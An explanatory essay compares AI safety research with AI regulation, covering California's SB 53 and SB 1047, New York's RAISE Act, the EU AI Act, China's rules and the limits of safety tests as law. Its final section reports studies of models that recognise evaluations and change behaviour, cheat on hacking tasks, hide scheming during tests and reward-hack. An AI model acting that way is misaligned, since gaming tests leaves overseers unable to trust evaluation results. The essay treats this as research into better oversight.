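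President Trump's position is hard to state because news outlets disagree about a crucial word. On 19 November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, then quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust".

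Other outlets reported the word as "globalist", including Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), and Kommersant in *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), a Russian report that cites CBS News. The two words sound somewhat alike, so one group of reporters may have misheard the speech.

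A president who opposes "globalist" regulation could still sign a strict American law, but one who opposes "robust" regulation presumably would not. The rest of Trump's sentence, about anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, fits either version. IANS adds that the pool's excerpts contained no new executive action, bill or rule to be withdrawn, so the speech changed nobody's legal duties. Days earlier, according to Business Standard, the US had moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. Whichever word he used, Trump evidently did not oppose every government control on AI.

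### California and New York

The clearest American safety duties come from two states. California passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carries out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.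 Anthropic's later federal draft used the same thresholds.

Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

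SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework largely to the company. It does not set a safety threshold that a model must meet or let California block a release. But a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty, whereas in the second stage of the chemical-weapons example, a company could ignore its own policy and suffer only criticism. The law constrains a company less if its framework is vague, because the company has made fewer specific commitments that it could break. A developer can also rewrite its framework, though it must publish the new version and explain any material change.

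New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours after determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

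The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that prohibition. Both versions are meant to promote safety, but the original would have required a legal judgment about the model itself, while the final one mainly requires developers to tell the public and the state what they are doing.

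Congress could pass a federal statute that preempts both laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### Britain's institute

Britain separates testing from regulation more explicitly than any other government discussed here. Its taskforce on advanced models became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In the founding document, the government said the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. The institute researches the risks of advanced models and tests models from leading developers, usually with their cooperation. For example, Fable's developer sought the institute's help in testing the model's safeguards but did not need its permission to release the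 model.

In February 2025, days after Vance's speech in Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's stated scope, though it had already given most of its attention to dangerous capabilities. The institute had no legal powers over developers before or after the change.

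British companies still have to obey laws that apply to AI. The data protection regulator can act against a company that misuses personal information to train a model, and the medicines regulator oversees diagnostic software that counts as a medical device. But Britain has no law aimed specifically at frontier models. The Labour government promised one in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament and mentioned requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Ministers then postponed the bill and had not introduced it by the end of 2025.

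The delay means the institute depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily. A company that expects an unfavourable result can decline to share its model, or share it too late for much testing. But developers may be more open with scientists who cannot fine them. A law could try to combine enforcement with this openness by giving the power to punish to a different body, much as American aviation separates accident investigators from regulators.

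### The European Union's product law

The AI Act treats many AI systems as products. European law has long required manufacturers of machinery, toys and medical devices to show that their goods meet essential safety requirements before attaching the CE mark and putting them on the market. The Act extends this method to AI. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, allow human oversight and assess whether the system complies. In most cases they make that assessment themselves.

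The Act goes beyond ordinary product safety because it also protects fundamental rights. A system can count as high-risk if it controls a safety component in a machine or if an employer uses it to choose between job applicants. The biased hiring model described earlier would therefore fall within the Act, even though it could not physically injure anyone. Its provider would have to examine the training data for bias. The Act also bans some practices no matter how thoroughly the system has been tested, including certain forms of social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, software that infers employees' emotions at work.

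When the Act does not ban a practice, it often protects rights through product safety methods. For example, a rejected applicant benefits from the provider's risk management and records, and may be entitled to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The Act gives her no general right to refuse assessment by a machine.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models. Every provider must meet documentation and copyright requirements, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These extra duties apply to models with high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Systemic risk includes large-scale threats to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so here too the Act does not separate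 safety from rights.

The code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. It is separate from the code on labelling AI-generated content. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test each model against that limit, and send the Commission a report on the model. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

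A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, or sign only part of it, as xAI did with the Safety and Security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it does so in some other way. The code is voluntary in a different sense from Trump's Joint Commitment, which is not backed by any law.

The EU AI Act does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which remain the responsibility of member states. The American arrangement is almost the reverse, since national security is the main reason for federal testing. Both the EU and the US government are concerned about commercial models that could help an attacker.

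European lawmakers have postponed parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. They did so mainly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
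| August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education |
| August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The parts of the law that look most like AI safety in the narrow sense are therefore enforceable earlier than those that protect people from unfair decisions. The Commission can already act against a provider that fails to assess whether its model could help make a weapon. The women the hiring model rejected must rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination, until the end of 2027.

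### China's one word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Translators choose between the English words by context, and not always consistently. *Anquan* appears in the Chinese titles of both China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* and a standard usually translated as *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, but an English reader could think the two documents cover different subjects. Even in Chinese, readers have to learn from the text whether the danger is an accident, an attack or a threat to the state.

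China's binding rules cover all three. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued interim measures for generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must respect intellectual property and personal information and take steps against discrimination. They must also uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that could incite people to overthrow the state. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete an *anquan* assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities. Companies generally do this before launch, so in practice it works much like a licence.

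The assessment is broad. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published technical requirements that list 31 risks for providers to check, including subversion, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Testers use one bank of questions that a chatbot should refuse and another that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics, history or religion at all.

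An engineer could run this test much like the chemical-weapons test, by sending requests and counting the refusals. The count does not distinguish answers that are dangerous to the public from answers that are only unwelcome to the government. For people who worry that "safety" can justify any control over AI, China's rules are a stronger example than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. But they do not show that safety laws lead to censorship, because the Chinese government censored the internet long before it regulated chatbots.

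The *AI Safety Governance Framework* is closer to what Western researchers mean by AI safety. TC260 published the first version in September 2024 and a second a year later. It classifies risks and recommends technical and organisational responses. The risks it discusses include misuse of knowledge about weapons and people losing control of advanced AI. The framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it, including on loss of control. The strictest rules on chatbots concern what they tell the public.

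China has no single statute comparable to the AI Act. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan referred only in general terms to legislation for the healthy development of AI. Lawmakers meanwhile added AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law. The amended law, in force since January 2026, supports AI research and calls for better ethical rules, closer monitoring of risks and stronger *anquan* supervision.

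## Why policy debate confuses the two

People often confuse AI safety with AI regulation. A September 2026 Fox Business headline, *Top AI companies call for safety measures while critics warn regulation could stifle innovation* (Revell, 2026), presents the critics as answering the companies. But a company can take safety measures that no law requires, and someone who opposes regulation might welcome them.

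### Shared names, people and practices

Legislators often put "safety" in the names of their laws. SB 1047 was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and New York's RAISE Act is short for "Responsible AI Safety and Education". The British and American testing institutes, which had no power to regulate, also had "safety" in their names until their governments renamed them. In 2026 the legislators who wrote state AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked AI companies to agree to slow development until safety research catches up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the announcement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, uses "safety" for binding statutes, a voluntary agreement and scientific research.

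Some organisations also do both research and lobbying. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of three sponsors of SB 1047. When the state senate passed the bill, Hendrycks, the Center's director, called the vote "a landmark moment for AI safety". The evidence that research and lobbying share funders is less direct. Narayanan and Kapoor found that effective altruist funders backed the groups that produced much of the early evidence on misuse, and Curi found safety donors spending heavily on elections, but neither showed that the same donors did both.

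Politicians who dislike the lobbying may treat the research as part of it. According to Andrews's *The outlook for AI safety regulation in the US*, Senator Ted Cruz asked the US attorney general in November 2024 to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, as a foreign agent trying to influence American policy.

Company practices can become legal duties and keep their old names. By 2024 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all adopted safety frameworks, and SB 1047 would have required every developer of a very large model to adopt one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", as quoted in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Under the bill's final text, a court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care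 could compare its framework with those of developers of similarly powerful models (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). If one company's researchers invented a better test of a model's knowledge of chemical weapons, and the company added it to its framework, its competitors might find it harder to defend themselves in court even though the law had not changed.

Companies themselves sometimes blur the difference between AI safety and AI regulation. In a letter opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order on AI, which it described as including voluntary commitments. But companies cannot sign an executive order. As OpenAI explains elsewhere in the letter, it and other companies made their commitments to the White House in July 2023. Biden issued the order three months later, and it required large developers to report safety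 results to the government.

Both sides of a dispute over a bill can also gain by equating the bill with safety. Supporters can accuse opponents of not caring about safety. The Nation introduced Lessig's *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024) by saying that powerful tech interests were trying to kill the bill "despite claiming to support AI safety". Opponents gain if voters take "safety" to mean government control. Cruz wrote in his letter that technocrats and academics use the word to mean disinformation, bias and environmental risks, and that people who "peddle such hyperbole" want to control information as well as AI.

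### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, along with some expensive modified versions of them. It was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. It also included other similarly serious harms, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

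| Stage | What a developer would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model from theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol |
| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards |
| Every year | Review its procedures, send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor |
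| After a safety incident | Tell the attorney general within 72 hours |

The bill would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. Safety researchers were already doing much of the work in the table, and the bill would have added deadlines, auditors and enforcement by the attorney general.

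People who all said they wanted safe AI disagreed about whether this bill would be a good law. Four professors supported it in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton helped invent modern machine learning, and Stuart Russell directs a research centre on AI safety. The four professors called the bill "remarkably light-touch" because it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. They also argued that companies had strong incentives to break voluntary commitments.

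Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, another eminent researcher, opposed SB 1047. In a Fortune commentary, Li (2024) wrote that legislation is "critical to the safe and effective advancement of AI" but that this bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict. She also feared that programmers would stop building on open models if the original developer had to be able to switch them off. The final text largely addressed the second concern by limiting the shutdown requirement to models the developer controls, which would exclude a copy on a student's computer. Her concern about liability was harder to dismiss, because developers would still have had to take care that modified versions of their models did not cause critical harm.

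OpenAI supported SB 1047's goal of ensuring that companies develop and deploy frontier models safely, but wanted the federal government to pursue it. It argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that federal agencies have more expertise in them than a state does. The four professors had already answered this objection by saying that Congress was gridlocked, and in late 2026 Congress was still considering rival bills. Some of OpenAI's staff disagreed with the company, and at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI and other leading developers signed a letter supporting the bill.

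Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, and Anthropic both thought the science of AI safety was immature, but they drew different conclusions. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren objected that developers still lacked standard evaluations that could show with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm. She wanted legislators to set the bill aside for further study. Anthropic (2024) answered this type of objection in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom. If nobody yet knows the best methods, it argued, a law should require companies to have a safety plan without dictating its contents, and make them more liable if a poor plan leads to disaster. Companies would then have a reason to improve the science.

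After legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, the company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but it worried that the attorney general could act before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for a less prescriptive bill and received one about halfway between its proposal and the original, so its support reflects the amendments as well as its general views on safety.

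Lofgren also complained that the bill largely ignored misinformation and discrimination. Three months later, Cruz attacked the idea of AI safety for including those subjects. Both were suspicious of measures presented as "safety", but a bill that satisfied one would have offended the other.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Los Angeles Times headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that he opposed safety rules. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month.

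Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by the cost and scale of their training. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". It would also hold large models to strict standards even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted the law to consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data.

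The setting in which an AI system is used is a good guide to some dangers, such as bias in hiring, but a poor guide to the ones SB 1047 addressed, because someone who wants help making a pathogen can ask a general chatbot at home. Newsom was right that small models might give the same help, but that is a reason to extend the rules to them too.

Newsom also accepted a computing threshold a year later, in SB 53. After the veto, he turned to a group of researchers led by Li for new proposals, Fortune (2024) reported. Li had been a leading opponent of SB 1047, but she helped shape the next AI safety bill: SB 53 drew on her group's recommendations, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold but not its ban on dangerous releases, so Newsom may have minded the threshold less when the duties attached to it were lighter.

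### Two meanings of "regulate AI"

Much of the disagreement over SB 1047 was about what a law should regulate. Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues that debate on AI often goes wrong on this question. In *Regulating AI Development*, a June 2026 paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, he objects to "treating 'regulate AI' as a single coherent project". Governments can regulate the use of AI in areas such as lending, medical diagnosis and policing. They can also try to regulate the development of more capable models. Koonin considers rules on use workable and notes that many already exist, but he doubts that any country can control development worldwide. He argues that if people merge the two projects, the success of rules on use makes limits on development look more practical than they are.

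SB 1047 would have regulated the development of AI, but several of its opponents asked for rules on its use. Newsom wanted attention to high-risk settings, while Li and Lofgren pointed to bias and deepfakes. OpenAI proposed that states deal with problems such as biased hiring and that the federal government deal with frontier models. Almost everyone in the dispute could therefore have agreed that California should regulate AI without agreeing on what the rules should say.

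Some rules fall between Koonin's categories. SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models would have applied after a company had trained a model but before customers used it. Koonin himself wants the law to make American developers keep records of their safety evaluations and incidents and show them to a government body. That would impose a duty on developers without capping their models' capabilities.

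His own position also doesn't fit the usual labels. He wants public money for interpretability research but opposes requiring government approval before release, so calling him either "pro-safety" or "anti-regulation" would leave out half of what he thinks.

### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. He said he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity", according to The Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. Taken literally, this statement was only a choice of topic. A speaker who prefers to talk about opportunity might still want more safety research, stricter laws, both or neither.

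Vance's audience heard a position on regulation. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the speech a "full-throated rejection" of the European approach to regulation. The Associated Press report *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) also treated regulation as the main subject. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Richards (2025) praised Vance for moving "beyond safety debates". He cited the renaming of Britain's institute as evidence that other countries were changing their approach too, but the renaming did not free any company from any rule.

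These listeners understood Vance correctly. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the four priorities he announced: avoiding excessive regulation, American leadership in AI, systems free of ideological bias, and growth that benefits workers. He used "safety" in the same way when he warned about large companies that ask governments for "safety regulations", as quoted in Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy*.

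The shorthand hid Vance's view of safety apart from regulation. He warned other countries that an authoritarian partner might "infiltrate, dig in, and seize your information infrastructure", a danger many people would count under AI security. He also said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters", as RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) records. In that passage he did not explain which concerns remained or who should deal with them, so an official could have read it as a reason either to keep testing models for dangerous capabilities or to stop.

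### What the polls asked

Both sides of the SB 1047 dispute commissioned polls in 2024, and each side got the result it wanted.

| Who commissioned the poll | How the question described the bill | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation | Companies must conduct safety tests, and are liable for catastrophic harm if they did not take precautions | About 70% of Californians in late August |
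| Economic Security Project, a sponsor of the bill | Companies must test for safety risks and add reasonable safeguards, or the attorney general could hold them accountable | 78% of registered voters nationally |
| Center for AI Safety, a sponsor | Almost the same wording as the Economic Security Project's | 77% of Californians |
| California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent | A new state agency would determine how companies can develop models, and small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars | 28%, with 46% opposed |

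The gap between 28% and 70% or more is too large to be due to chance. The Chamber's question never mentioned safety. It also misled people about the bill, since few small startups spend $100 million on training a model. The bill would have created a nine-member board with a say over which models the law covered, but no agency that told companies how to build them. The other three questions mentioned safety or catastrophe but left out costs, the annual audits, and the duties that applied before training.

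All four questions asked people to accept or reject a whole package. Someone who wanted companies to test their models, but did not want the attorney general to sue them, had no way to say so. The Center for AI Safety's poll came closest to separating the general idea of safety regulation from the specific proposal. It found that 77% supported the proposal, while 86% said it was important for California to develop "AI safety regulations". Some people may like the idea of safety regulation more than a particular version of it. But it is easier to call something important than to support it, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

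Polls that ask people to choose between safety rules and faster progress create a similar problem. People who want more safety research but no new laws have to pick an answer they don't believe, and so do people who think good rules would speed progress by making the public trust AI. A survey would be more informative if it asked separately whether the government should fund safety research, whether companies should test their models, whether the law should require them to, and whether officials should be able to block a release. Many people might answer yes to the first two questions and no to the last.

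A survey would also need to separate the use of AI from its development. Koonin thinks Americans who resist AI object mostly to its energy needs and to its use in areas such as hiring, policing and the media. If he is right, a majority that supports "regulating AI" might want rules for employers and have no settled opinion about frontier models. The SB 1047 polls cannot test this because they all concerned a bill on development.

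### What the confusion costs

Confusing the two may lead governments to cut useful technical work because it sounds like regulation, but the evidence for this is thin. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published soon after Vance's speech, reported that the US AI Safety Institute might soon lose staff and that it was unclear which projects would suffer. In Britain, some safety work, such as preventing AI from generating child sexual abuse material, appeared to be continuing. Chris Sestito, who runs an AI security company, worried that people would come to see AI safety as a form of censorship. But he also thought that government efforts up to then had been "largely ineffective anyway", in which case cutting them would do little harm. Governments certainly changed the names, but to show a real loss, someone would have to identify a test or research project that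 they ended because of what the word "safety" suggested.

Bad laws could also damage the reputation of safety research. Anthropic told Newsom that one of the worst things that could happen to work on catastrophic risk was for people to associate it with "burdensome or illogical rules". It thought SB 1047 drew so much opposition partly because the bill's supporters recognised this danger too late. Cruz's request for an investigation suggests the fear was reasonable, although one senator's letter does not show that researchers in general lost credibility.

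The polls are good evidence that voters judge a bill by how it is described, but little evidence about legislators and governors, who can read the text. Newsom, Lofgren and Anthropic all argued about thresholds, evaluations and enforcement, and none of them accepted or rejected SB 1047 because of its name. Businesses may be more easily confused. The lawyer Lily Li told Andrews that AI safety bills often combine unrelated aims, so companies that have never faced such rules struggle to understand what they must do. Another lawyer, Zoe Argento, had heard from businesses that were considering giving up AI because of how a state might regulate it. These are two lawyers' impressions, and Argento's clients seem to have worried less about what the rules were called than about the rules themselves, such as having to let people opt out.

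People can also use research and voluntary promises to argue for delaying a law. OpenAI's letter listed its voluntary commitments among the existing efforts to address AI risks, but the company also asked for federal regulation, so it was not offering its own work as a complete substitute. Newsom's veto message is a clearer example. He cited the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was developing as evidence that experts were already working on the problem. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that guidance, which they were otherwise free to ignore.

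## Whether safety tests can serve as legal requirements

A legislature can require safety tests for AI models, as it requires crash tests for cars, if the tests are good enough. With inadequate tests, dangerous models may pass and be certified as safe. People who agree about what "AI safety" means can still disagree about when to legislate. In the dispute over SB 1047, Lofgren and Anthropic both thought the science of AI safety was immature, but only Lofgren wanted to wait for it to mature before legislating.

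### What the law needs from a test

To serve as a legal requirement, a safety test for AI models would need a defined threshold, repeatable results, an independent tester and a consequence for failure. A roadside breath test for alcohol works well as a legal requirement because it has all four. The law sets a limit, so drivers and courts know what counts as failing. Two approved devices give nearly the same reading for the same driver. A police officer carries out the test, and a driver who fails can lose their licence.

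China requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, which is a clear threshold because testers only have to count refusals. It is harder to say how much help with a chemical weapon is too much. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain. Companies must therefore decide for themselves what the law requires of them, while researchers still disagree about the methods.

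For some dangers, published tests barely exist. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. None of the questions measured whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. Specialists do study some of these abilities. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models can get past monitoring programs. But a regulator needs a test it can apply to every developer in the same way.

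Outsiders can seldom repeat a developer's safety tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) observes that results become less reproducible as the stakes rise. Image recognition researchers usually publish their code and data, but a company that says its model gives no dangerous help with biological weapons may publish only a prose summary. Third parties could not reproduce the safety results for Claude Mythos Preview, even though it came with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by two outside bodies.

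Some of this secrecy is reasonable, as with the government's hacking tests, and a developer could also train its model to pass a published test. The paper therefore proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, let reviewers examine sensitive material in confidence. A company that refused even this could not use its result to claim that a model was below a danger threshold. A regulator could adopt the same rule.

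Independent testers exist, but they depend on the companies. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two of whom were senior AI officials in the US government, note that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and for one release at a time. According to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), the tester METR receives computing credits from AI companies it works with. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that there is not yet an independent private market for checking AI developers, so the government must do the checking at first.

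A legislature can decide what happens when a model fails a safety test without any science. The American and British testing centres cannot impose consequences, and Hatheway argues that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The Fable 5 directive had the opposite fault because it imposed a severe consequence without a published threshold.

### When a model recognises the test

Breath tests also have the advantage that a driver who recognises one cannot sober up on the spot, whereas a model that recognises a safety test might behave well until the test is over. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

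That figure does not show that the model behaved differently, since even an honest taxpayer may wonder whether an inspector will check a return. A regulator needs to know how much the suspicion changes a model's behavior, and the evidence conflicts.

In some experiments, models behaved better when they had reason to suspect a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task that it could complete by cheating. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

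Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for the same effect in Mythos 5.2. It judged that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

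An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found a gap in the other direction. It examined how AI agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

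*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, contains evidence of both effects. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But in one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse a hazardous instruction to pour. It then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and followed the instruction.

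If the bias always ran one way by a known amount, a regulator could correct for it with a stricter limit. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, show what happens when the amount is unknown. They imagine a test for scheming, in which a model secretly acts against its developer's wishes. Let *T* be the rate of scheming in the test, *U* the rate in real use, and *D* the difference between them:

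*D* = *T* − *U*, so *U* = *T* − *D*

Suppose the model schemes in 5% of tests and the acceptable limit in real use is 10%. If the model behaves the same everywhere, *D* (the test rate minus the rate in real use) is zero and the model meets the limit. If it hides its scheming whenever it recognises a test, *D* might be −20 percentage points. The rate in real use would then be 5 − (−20) = 25%, far over the limit, even though the model passed the test. Repeating the test would measure the test rate more precisely but would not reveal the rate in real use. To estimate *D*, testers must also run the same tasks under conditions close to ordinary use.

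The size of *D* in this example is invented, but an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, discussed in the paper, suggests that its sign is realistic. A model's covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested.

A test result showing that a model can do something is much more reliable than one suggesting that it can't. If a chatbot gives working instructions for a chemical weapon during a test, it is able to give them, whether or not it detected the test. If it refuses, the regulator learns less, because the model might refuse only when it detects a test, or the testers might have used poor prompts. Lawmakers can therefore be more confident using a test to trigger duties, such as stronger safeguards for a model that shows a dangerous ability, than using the same test to clear a model for release.

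Even high scores need checking, because models can cheat to get them. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports AISI's results for five leading models on hacking tasks. Each model broke the rules in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs, for example by searching the web for the answer. AISI treats these figures as minimums, since its monitor may have missed some attempts. A regulator that looked only at the score could overestimate a model's skill at hacking.

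### Tests that resemble real use

Testers can make their tests harder to recognise. In AISI's simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, models were substantially less likely than in the standard version to consider that they might be in a test. A more capable model may still notice details that an earlier one missed.

OpenAI has tried using real conversations to test models before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had held with an existing model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, used these counts as forecasts, and compared them with what the new model did after release. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

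The researchers looked at kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. For forbidden content such as sexual material, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual method, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right 54% of the time, little better than chance. This is strong evidence against judging a new model by difficult prompts alone, although it comes from one company and a few categories.

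The better method still made large errors. It forecast that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, 1.7 times in every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. If a law had set the limit at 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and exceeded the limit afterward. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was not reliably better than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

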